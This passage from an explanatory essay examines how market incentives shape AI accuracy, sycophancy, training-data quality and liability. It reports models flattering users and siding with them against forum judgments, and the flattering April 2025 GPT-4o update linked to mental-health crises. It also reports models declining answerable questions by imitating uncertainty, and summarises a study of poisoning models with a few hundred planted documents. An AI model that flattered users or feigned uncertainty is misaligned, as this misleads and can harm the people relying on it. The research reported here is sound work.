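Google's Gemini 4 Argon was far less likely to guess. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and Argon's was 4%. A low rate alone proves little, because a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. The very small LFM3-1.7B came third on this measure with 8%. Argon's net score was below the top three, so it must have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable. If it got 60 out of 100 right, for instance, it would have got one or two wrong.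 A customer would then prefer it to Fable if a wrong answer costs more than about 1.8 times what a right one is worth. The law firm in the example would still have to check either model's answers, at least on questions this hard. Without checking, it would lose about $5,000 per hundred questions with Argon and about $56,000 with Fable.

Commercial products can also search for information, and Kalai and colleagues cited several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But a model trained on ordinary tests still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

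A single model might serve both the law firm and the pub if each customer could state in its instructions how confident the model must be before it answers. The model could then hold back for the law firm and guess freely for the pub. To do this, it would need a good estimate of its own chance of being right, and commercial training may damage that estimate. Kalai and colleagues, who suggested testing models for this ability, reprinted OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the company applied reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards.

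Models can also abstain for the wrong reasons. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that adding an extra option to a question could make a model decline to answer, even though its reasoning contained the correct answer. They concluded that developers had trained models to imitate uncertainty. If the abstaining model in the table also declined 10 questions it could have answered, it would be worth $3,500 to a law firm that trusted it, still well above $2,300. The casual user would get $7 instead of $8.46 and would switch to the model that guesses.

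### What users vote for

Much of the evidence on users' preferences comes from arenas, websites where people enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Voters don't pay for the answer they choose, and most lose nothing by choosing the worse one, so they resemble casual users more than law firms.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 128,000 contests from mid-2024 and mid-2025 on the website Arena, where users vote between two AI answers. A separate AI model graded each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the paper estimated how accuracy, length and layout affected the vote. Accuracy mattered most, but mainly because voters rejected inaccurate answers. When length and layout were equal, the average user chose an answer graded 7 over one graded 3 in 73% of cases, but chose one graded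 10 over one graded 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than average beat an equally accurate answer of average length 60% of the time. About one user in six gave accuracy no weight.

Voters may be less indifferent to accuracy than they appear, because the AI grader makes mistakes. When it marks down a correct answer, a voter who prefers that answer seems not to care about accuracy. A second grader placed 81% of the answers in the same band (low, middle or high) as the first. The voters also saw much weaker models than today's, though that may have given them more errors to notice.

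According to the same estimates, a tentative answer won a little under 48% of the time against an equally accurate one without the hedging. This penalty is small, and voters' tastes varied, but it gives a developer who trains on votes a reason to remove the phrases that would warn a reader that an answer is uncertain.

Tailoring an answer to a user's taste increased its appeal more than perfecting its facts did. Fradkin and colleagues added a note about a user's preferences to the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in their comparison. They predicted that the tailored answers would beat the model's ordinary ones 68% of the time, compared with 57% for raising an answer's factual accuracy from 7 to 10. The users were simulated, with known tastes, and much of the gain came from adding links for those who like them. Still, adding a note to the instructions costs far less than training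 a more accurate model.

French voters also seem to respond to presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They compared the two answers in each contest, controlling for which models wrote them. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds somewhat more. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all such features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places.

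They did not conclude that the voters were wrong. A longer answer may be more complete, bold text can help a reader find the point, and the adjusted ranking agreed no better with independent tests of ability. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller arena where the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but the ten models' ratings also rose with their scores on ordinary benchmarks (correlation 0.73). Voters seem to favour more capable models. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, scoring ten points higher on an index of benchmarks was associated with a win rate of about 53%, after adjusting for the accuracy and style of the particular answer.

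### Why flattery sells

Users may reward agreement even when it is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by comparing replies from 11 AI models with replies from people. The models' replies approved of what a user had done 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models' replies took the poster's side in 51% of them.

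The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one of them, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, half of the participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other half used a version that treated it as unjustified. Those who were told they were right became more convinced of it and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% better and their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Across the experiments, the gain in rated quality ranged from 9% to 15%.

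This comparison probably exaggerates the market value of flattery, because the other chatbot expressed disapproval, and some of the 13% may come from people who dislike being scolded. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions, which people do not always act on.

The participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they would not have counted its praise as an error. The other person in the quarrel, who might otherwise have received an apology, has no say over which chatbot the participant uses.

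### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found that flattery appealed to users of its own product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised users excessively, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

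OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an automated system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. OpenAI later believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main part of the score, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong.

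*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that users in a trial had preferred a flattering version of the chatbot, known internally as HH, and had been more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results.

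Users complained almost at once of absurd compliments, and one got an encouraging reply to the idea of a café for soggy cereal. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also promised to delay future releases over behaviour problems, even when the trials looked good.

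Complaints from users who recognised the flattery forced a correction within four days. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the restored version, from March, also flattered users too much, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and programming than earlier versions. Through the spring and summer, some people talked to it for hours a day. The reporters found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of these people died. Customers like these kept using the product when it failed them, so they would have counted as satisfied in the company's figures for returning users.

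In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5. The new model was less flattering and, according to outside experts, safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. The accompanying goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. By early 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but its planned retirement on 13 February set off protests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. A small group clearly valued the old personality highly. The 0.1% figure does not measure how many others had liked the flattery, because most people use whichever model appears when they open the program.

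### Who would pay for more caution

Abstention and extra checks also cost the developer money. A user who gets "I don't know" in reply to 20 of 100 questions may switch to another product. Extra checks use more computing per answer, and casual users may barely notice the improvement. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that if a developer generated ten answers from the same model and sent the one the average user should like best, it would beat a single answer only 56% of the time. Under a flat monthly subscription, the developer would have to pay for generating all ten.

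The usual reply is that businesses will pay for correct answers. If a quick answer costs a cent to produce and a carefully checked one costs ten cents, the extra nine cents would use up nearly all of the casual user's benefit in the example, but it would be small compared with the $50 the law firm saves with each right answer. Under metered pricing, the developer can also charge for the extra computing.

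Some companies that sell AI to businesses do make accuracy a condition. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks in 24 practice areas. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A single fabrication might similarly discredit a lawyer's otherwise good work in court.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, so its lead in the knowledge test is also consistent with the idea that these customers reward reliability. The lead does not prove this, because Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy and the best net score, and a customer who cared only about the number of right answers would choose it too. A better test would be whether businesses pay more for a model that gives fewer right answers but far fewer wrong ones.

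For now, customers pay for correct answers mainly where errors are expensive and someone finds them. Developers with many business customers have a reason to give those customers careful answers, but that incentive need not extend to people on a free plan.

### Answers that the customer cannot judge

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after using it. Medical treatment is a standard example, because a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether it was necessary. A seller of such goods can overcharge or skimp without losing the customer.

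Whether an AI answer is a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, depends on the question and on who asks it. Faults in code often show at once, but a security flaw can stay hidden for years. An experienced tax lawyer can recognise an invented rule that her client cannot. Advice about a quarrel is even harder to judge, because there may be no agreed right answer even afterwards. The same subscription covers all of these, and people tend to be worst at judging answers to the questions they most need help with.

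Experience is a limited guide to which model is more accurate, even for a user who can recognise every error. Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy grades, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. A user comparing two models whose average grades differ by one point would therefore need to grade about 65 answers from each to be reasonably sure which was better. A company can run such a trial before signing a contract, but few private subscribers will, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

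Independent tests let buyers benefit from checks they could not do themselves. But these tests cover questions with known answers, and a developer can improve its score on those without improving its advice on anything else.

Answers that cite sources help more, but only if some readers open the sources. When answers were equally accurate, the average Arena voter was about indifferent between one with a link and one without, though some voters liked links very much and others disliked them about as strongly. Only 4% of the answers contained a link, and a link in an answer from 2024 or 2025 may well have been useless. Still, a developer that trained its model on those votes would have had no reason, on average, to show readers where its facts came from.

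## Whether developers gain from accurate training data

Developers have some reason to care whether their training text is true, because errors in it add to the errors a model would make anyway, as Kalai and colleagues showed. But the reward is indirect, since no one pays developers for each false sentence they remove. Developers pay for text that improves their models, and courts can make them pay for text they took unlawfully.

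### True, useful and lawful data

Training data can be true, useful or lawfully obtained without having the other two properties. An old telephone directory may have been accurate and free to copy, but a model learns almost nothing from it. A novel describes events that never happened, but it teaches a model how people talk and how a long story holds together. Forum posts full of bad medical advice can help a model learn how patients describe their symptoms.

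Lawfulness depends on how the developer got the text. According to Midpage's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, bought and scanned millions of used print books, and put both into one central library. A chapter on drug interactions has the same effect on a model whether it came from a pirate site or a second-hand bookshop. A lawfully bought guide to miracle cures can still be inaccurate.

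A developer can therefore profit from training on false or pirated text, at least until someone sues. It gains from accurate text only where false text makes its product worse in a way customers notice.

### What a developer gains from clean data

The AI company xAI told a court that developers spend significant time and money to find high-quality training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In its original complaint, it called datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI was arguing against disclosure and had a strong incentive to stress the value of its data. Still, its argument makes sense, because a developer that cleans a public collection and keeps the result private gains an advantage that rivals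 must pay to reproduce.

Filtering is the cheapest way to clean data. Software can remove spam, duplicates and garbled pages because they look different from good text. But a well-written article with a wrong date looks like one with the right date, so filtering for quality removes few such errors. Developers can also have a model rewrite poor text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that rewritten low-quality web pages gave competitive results when the training mix also included a strong collection of other text. However, rewriting a false page clearly doesn't correct it, and may make it more convincing.

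Developers can also pay experts to write or grade answers. A pharmacist can correct a dose that no filter would have flagged. This costs far more per page, and *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies that supply such work often pay by the hour. Hourly pay rewards time spent, so the developer still has to check the quality of the work.

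Truth and usefulness coincide most closely in tasks that a computer can check. A developer can have a model write a thousand programs, run each one against a set of tests and train only on those that pass. Suppose that 30% of the programs are correct and that the tests accept every correct program and 1% of the faulty ones. The developer then keeps 300 correct programs and 7 faulty ones, so about 98% of the programs it trains on are correct, even though most of those the model wrote were faulty. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers. Developers have no such test for explanations of a war's causes or advice about a quarrel, and they have as much trouble judging these answers as their customers do.

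A developer may invest too little in data even when better data would clearly help. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that rents its model to competing businesses and found that the company may underinvest in safety, for example in collecting extra data, because those businesses keep part of the benefit.

### Training on the output of other models

Much new text on the web now comes from AI models, and developers that collect it may be training their next models on the mistakes of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new collection of the same size, trained the next model on that collection, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture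 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

Rare facts disappear first, and chance alone can remove them. Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 10,000 mentions a particular village, and that a model learns this frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 new sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, and a model trained only on those sentences can't learn about it. After five generations, the chance that the village has vanished is about 73%. If the developer keeps the original collection and adds the new text to it, the sentence about the village stays in the training data.

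Later work mostly studied such mixtures, which are closer to what developers do. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) trained models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data that included up to 50% text generated by other models. With up to 20% generated text, performance stayed within 3% of that of a model trained without any. Above 30%, it fell by 8 to 15%, with the largest drops in mathematics and programming. Larger models tolerated about twice as much generated text as smaller ones. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that mixing generated text with original web text worked better than using generated text alone, for every rewriting method tested.

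*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its training data is generated text. This does not contradict the experiments, because the proof concerns whether a model keeps improving as its developer adds data, while the experiments compare models of a given size trained on a given amount of data, where a small loss may be hard to see. *Context Collapse* also cites a complaint that researchers use the term "model collapse" for several different failures. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that accumulating data over successive rounds can prevent collapse but does not make the models better with each round.

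Model collapse would damage a developer's own product, so the developer has a selfish reason to keep old human writing, identify generated text and limit that text's share of its training data. It has much less reason to keep its own models' output off the web. If five developers each produced a fifth of that output, one that managed to mark or withhold all of its own would address a fifth of the problem at its own expense, and its rivals would get most of the benefit.

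### Planted documents

Someone may also put harmful text into the training data on purpose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measures how much of it an attacker would need. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents. They found that a few hundred documents were enough to affect a model, and that the number hardly changed with the size of the model or of its training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the text, which would be impractical for a large model.

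The largest models in the experiment were much smaller than those that frontier developers sell. If the result also holds for these larger models, a developer cannot rely on the quantity of its good data to offset the bad, and would have to find a tiny number of documents among billions. Ordinary filtering pays for itself because it raises average quality, but removing a few hundred documents would not measurably improve the average.

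Customers may not reward this work either, because a planted fault can stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger it. The developer's main financial reason to search for it is fear of the consequences if someone else finds it first.

### Sources that every developer uses

Developers still build their clean private datasets largely from public text. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) argues that training materials would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for them. It also argues that AI companies reuse the same basic public collections while spending more and more on proprietary ones. All developers therefore benefit from reliable newspapers, reference works and forums.

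Suppose a programming forum costs $10 million a year to run and is worth $4 million a year to each of five developers. The forum is worth $20 million a year to them together, so as a group they would gain by funding it. But no developer would pay the whole $10 million for a benefit of $4 million, and each would prefer that the other four pay for it. If the forum's text is free to copy, a developer that pays nothing gets the same data as one that pays. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) treats content creation as this kind of public good, in which people can benefit from others' work without contributing.

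AI products may also draw readers and writers away from these sources. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, asked whether an AI company could gain by sending some of them back. In their model, the company starts with no data about a new topic. In each round, users choose between the AI and a forum, depending on how good each is. The company can later train on the questions and answers that forum users write, but users who get an answer from the AI add nothing to that data.

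In their example there are ten rounds. After the forum has produced an amount *D* of data, the AI's accuracy is

1 − *e*^(−0.3*D*),

where one unit of *D* is what the forum produces in a round if everybody uses it. The forum is always worth 0.5 to its users. If the AI answers everyone who asks from the start, its accuracy reaches about 59% by the fifth round and it serves 71% of users. If it answers nobody for the first four rounds, its accuracy in the fifth is about 70% and it serves 88%. Over all ten rounds the company's revenue is about 5% higher, and users are about 8% better off.

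That example depends on some generous assumptions. Revenue rises with the square of the company's share of users, so a large share later is worth far more than a small share early on. If revenue rose in proportion to the share, the same four rounds of silence would cost the company about 15% of its revenue. Discounting future revenue more heavily has a similar effect. Taitler and Ben-Porat used a discount factor of 0.9 per round. With a factor of 0.63, the figure used earlier for a company that may lose its market to a rival, the silence would lower revenue by about 16% even if revenue still rose with the square of the share.

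The model also has only one AI company. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledged that with several, a user whom one company turned away might go to a competitor instead of the forum. Abstaining would then do less to replenish the forum. All the companies would benefit from the new data, but perhaps none would be willing to abstain.

### What has happened to forums

The best evidence of decline comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an estimate that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with the largest drops for the most popular programming languages. Another study put the average decline at 14%.

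The easiest questions disappeared first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics the site already covered well, so developers lose little when people stop asking them.

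These figures are shares, however. A rise from 15% to 54% means more advanced questions only if the total number of questions fell by less than about 72%. It also matters who answers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. Users who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers. Users who had mainly asked questions posted more, but askers accepted a smaller share of those answers, which had also become more similar to ChatGPT's. A developer that collected them might be collecting text produced by a rival's model or its own.

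Reddit, a much broader collection of forums, did not show a similar decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities for practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a relative decline of more than 3.4%. According to AI detectors, machine-written posts increased only slightly more in the advice communities, too little to hide the declines that others had reported.

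Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their comparison on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that different kinds of Reddit community were already growing apart at rates as large as the published effects of ChatGPT. Some earlier estimates may therefore reflect a trend that began before ChatGPT. This is a good reason to distrust any single percentage for Stack Overflow, but less reason to doubt that the questions people ask there changed abruptly. Programmers were also among the first to use AI heavily, so six months may have been too short for the same change to appear among people asking about leases.

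### Whether licences reward truth

A source can avoid the free-rider problem if it can keep out companies that do not pay. Reddit licensed its data to Google in February 2024, and OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow the same year. The money can keep a website running, though volunteers write the answers. A newspaper can use licence income to pay reporters. A developer has some reason to choose a newspaper with a reputation for accuracy, particularly if the developer's chatbot cites the articles.

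The price of training data depends on bargaining power as well as quality. In the model by Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, a publisher decides how much of its material to share with an AI company that competes for the same readers. The AI company can hire experts to replace whatever the publisher withholds. In their example, if the publisher shared nothing, the AI company would replace everything and the publisher would lose all its readers. The publisher does better by sharing 68% of its material, even though it has to pay the AI company to take it. It is then not worth it for the AI company to hire experts to replace the rest, and the publisher keeps 32% of the readers.

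Real publishers usually expect money, and the model takes the price as given instead of explaining how the two sides agree on it. It does show how a publisher with valuable, accurate material can be paid nothing for it. *Market Design for AI* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that when a market has one or a few large AI buyers, they can increase their profits by paying less and accepting lower quality. Writers then have too little reason to produce good work, even when licensing runs smoothly.

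### The Bartz settlement

The largest payment for training data so far came from a lawsuit. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which is lawful without permission, and called it "spectacularly" transformative, according to Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025). He also accepted the scanning of purchased books. But he rejected the argument that Anthropic could keep a library of pirated copies just because it would use some of them for training, according to Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025).

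Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). First payments, of about 70% of each award, were scheduled for late November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

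A book's accuracy did not affect whether it qualified for payment in the Anthropic settlement. The *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice* required that Anthropic had downloaded the book from one of two pirate libraries, that it had an ISBN or ASIN, and that it was registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Each qualifying work gets an equal share, as *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* explains. If both qualified, a pharmacology textbook and a guide to miracle cures would earn the same $3,000, while an accurate reference work that nobody had registered would earn nothing. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million copies, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), so only about one in fifteen led to a payment, though many were duplicates or foreign editions.

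The settlement makes piracy look more expensive than buying books, and it gives developers a reason to keep proof of purchase. If a used copy costs $20 to buy and scan, the lawful route costs 1/150 of the settlement's $3,000 per book. The total settlement was equal to about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, although by the third quarter of 2026 the company took in that much every eight days or so. But authors receive nothing when developers buy used copies of their books, and the settlement neither licenses future use nor binds courts in other cases.

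### What disclosure rules add

Buyers could reward accurate training data if they knew what the data were. California's law AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer cleaned them and why, and whether it used synthetic data, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The topics do not include whether the data are true. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

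California told the appeals court that information about training data helps consumers choose between models (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The disclosures so far are too vague for that. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, generated data, and data from users and human labellers, which would describe most of its competitors too. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argued that even a fuller list would leave out why developers chose particular data and how they judged its suitability. Orr made the same criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which also requires a "sufficiently detailed summary".

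More detail about training data could help buyers spot benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions of a test that buyers use to judge it. Researchers who supported California in court warned that undisclosed data can conceal this problem, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A buyer who relies on published accuracy scores would want to know about contamination before signing a contract.

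xAI is trying to have AB 2013 blocked as a violation of free speech and of its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later. California lawmakers were meanwhile considering a stricter bill, AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works they had used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objected that much of the necessary information does not exist.

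Orr noted that copyright law also gives developers a reason to be vague about their data sources. If a developer published a full list, careful buyers could check it for unreliable sources, but authors could also learn that their work had been used and sue.

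## Who bears the cost when a model does harm

Customers can leave a developer whose model harms them, but people who aren't customers can't put the same pressure on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called this a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts. They argued that companies have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is an AI system that produces intimate images of real people without their consent. The images harm the people shown in them, but the user who requested them may be a satisfied subscriber.

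Delay weakens the incentive because a company discounts costs it would pay years later, and discounts them heavily if a rival may take its market first. The incentive is also weaker when harm is spread across many people. A fault that costs ten million people $5 each does $50 million of damage, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover $5.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts carbon emissions, water use, electronic waste and misinformation among the costs that AI firms pass on to others, and argues that the firms should pay them. Misinformation is especially hard to price because nobody can trace the damage to a particular answer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent described the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms".

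Anthropic's prospectus covers many of these harms, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it presents them only as possible costs to Anthropic. With the charity Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. Those harmed include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label toxic text. Some of the cases involve other organisations' systems. A prospectus is written for investors, so leaving out the harm to other people is weak evidence about how much Anthropic cares. But the law makes a company count possible costs to itself carefully before it sells shares, and nothing comparable makes it count the harm to others.

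### One model and several companies that use it

Developers often sell to other companies, which then deal with the public. Tsoy calculated how much each side would invest in safety if it cared only about profit. In this analysis, one provider rents an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot may give wrong advice about cancelling a booking. Only the agencies face fines or a damaged reputation when such accidents happen.

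The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on making the model safer, for instance by collecting training data. Each agency then bargains with the provider separately over the fee. After that, each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

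where *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the agency's own. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data help an agency less than data about its own bookings. *β* is the speed at which accidents fall as data accumulate, *b* is the size of the accident costs that data can reduce, and *a* covers the costs that more data cannot remove.

Suppose *β* is 1, a batch of safety data costs an agency $1,000, and accidents lower the agency's yearly profit by $400,000 divided by the number of batches. With 10 batches, the agency loses $40,000 to accidents and spends $10,000 on data. With 20, it loses $20,000 and spends $20,000, the lowest possible total. If the provider has supplied the equivalent of 8 batches, the agency buys only 12, so the provider's work saves the agency money without making its chatbot safer. The chatbot becomes safer only if the provider supplies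 more than 20 batches' worth.

Tsoy found that the competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but it takes some of those sales from its rivals. If there are five agencies whose trips are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), the formulas imply that about $291,000 of the $400,000 is profit that the other four would gain. For the five together, accidents therefore cost only $109,000 divided by the number of batches, and about 10 batches each would be best. Each agency still buys 20 to avoid losing business to the others. If travellers' gains from lower prices are also counted, the best number rises to about 18.

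The agencies are overinvesting only by this calculation, which leaves out any harm they don't have to pay for. If the same accidents also cost outsiders $1.2 million divided by the number of batches, the best number of batches for society would be about 39, but the agencies would still buy 20.

The provider may invest too little even to serve the industry's own interests. Its 8 batches save each agency $8,000, or $40,000 for all five. If they cost the provider $30,000 to supply, the industry would gain $10,000. But with equal bargaining power, the provider recovers only half of the saving, $20,000, through a flat subscription, so it does not invest. Under metered pricing, which brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, it would recover only about $14,000, because a metered fee raises the agencies' cost per sale and leaves less profit to share. The agencies would gain by paying for the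 extra work together, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided what to spend.

This result can reverse in a market with many closely competing firms. The provider may supply so much safety data that the firms add none. Competition then makes the firms willing to pay more for a safer model, and the provider may invest more than is best for the industry.

Tsoy deliberately left catastrophes out of the model, which describes everyday errors that become rarer as a developer adds data. It assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful and that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. These assumptions are reasonable for a booking chatbot, but they make the model a poor guide to a race for the most capable system.

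An extension makes the provider pay for accidents too. If a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges the agencies a higher fee, and everyone invests and earns as before. Adding new liability on top of what the agencies already pay makes each avoidable accident more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages investment. The first effect is stronger when safety training can prevent most of the added costs. Otherwise the new liability may reduce investment.

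### How liability returns the cost

If a court makes a developer pay for the harm its model does to third parties, that harm becomes a business expense. Suppose screening out requests for scam letters would cost a developer $2 million a year and save pensioners $5 million. A developer that owes the pensioners nothing has no financial reason to screen. One that must compensate all of them saves a net $3 million by screening. But if only one victim in five can show which model wrote the letter, screening saves the developer just $1 million in damages, so it's cheaper to let the fraud continue.

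Liability also depends on what a victim has to prove. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explained that the main route under American law is negligence, where the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. Weil thought a developer that had run all the usual tests would probably escape liability when a criminal got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

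Weil proposed strict liability instead, which already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. They must pay for any damage they cause, however careful they were. Under this rule, a developer would have to consider whether releasing a model was worth the risk, as well as whether it had followed the industry's customs. Weil answered the objection that this would stifle innovation by arguing that liability would slow a developer substantially only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. His reply is strongest if developers can collect most of the benefits of their models, because a developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit would be too cautious.

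Responsibility for AI harm is also hard to assign. Bengio and colleagues noted that a model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, the business that deploys the application and the user may all have contributed to a harm. Victims often cannot trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Liability may discourage developers from publishing more, because their written findings about a danger could be used as evidence against them. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

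### What the courts have decided

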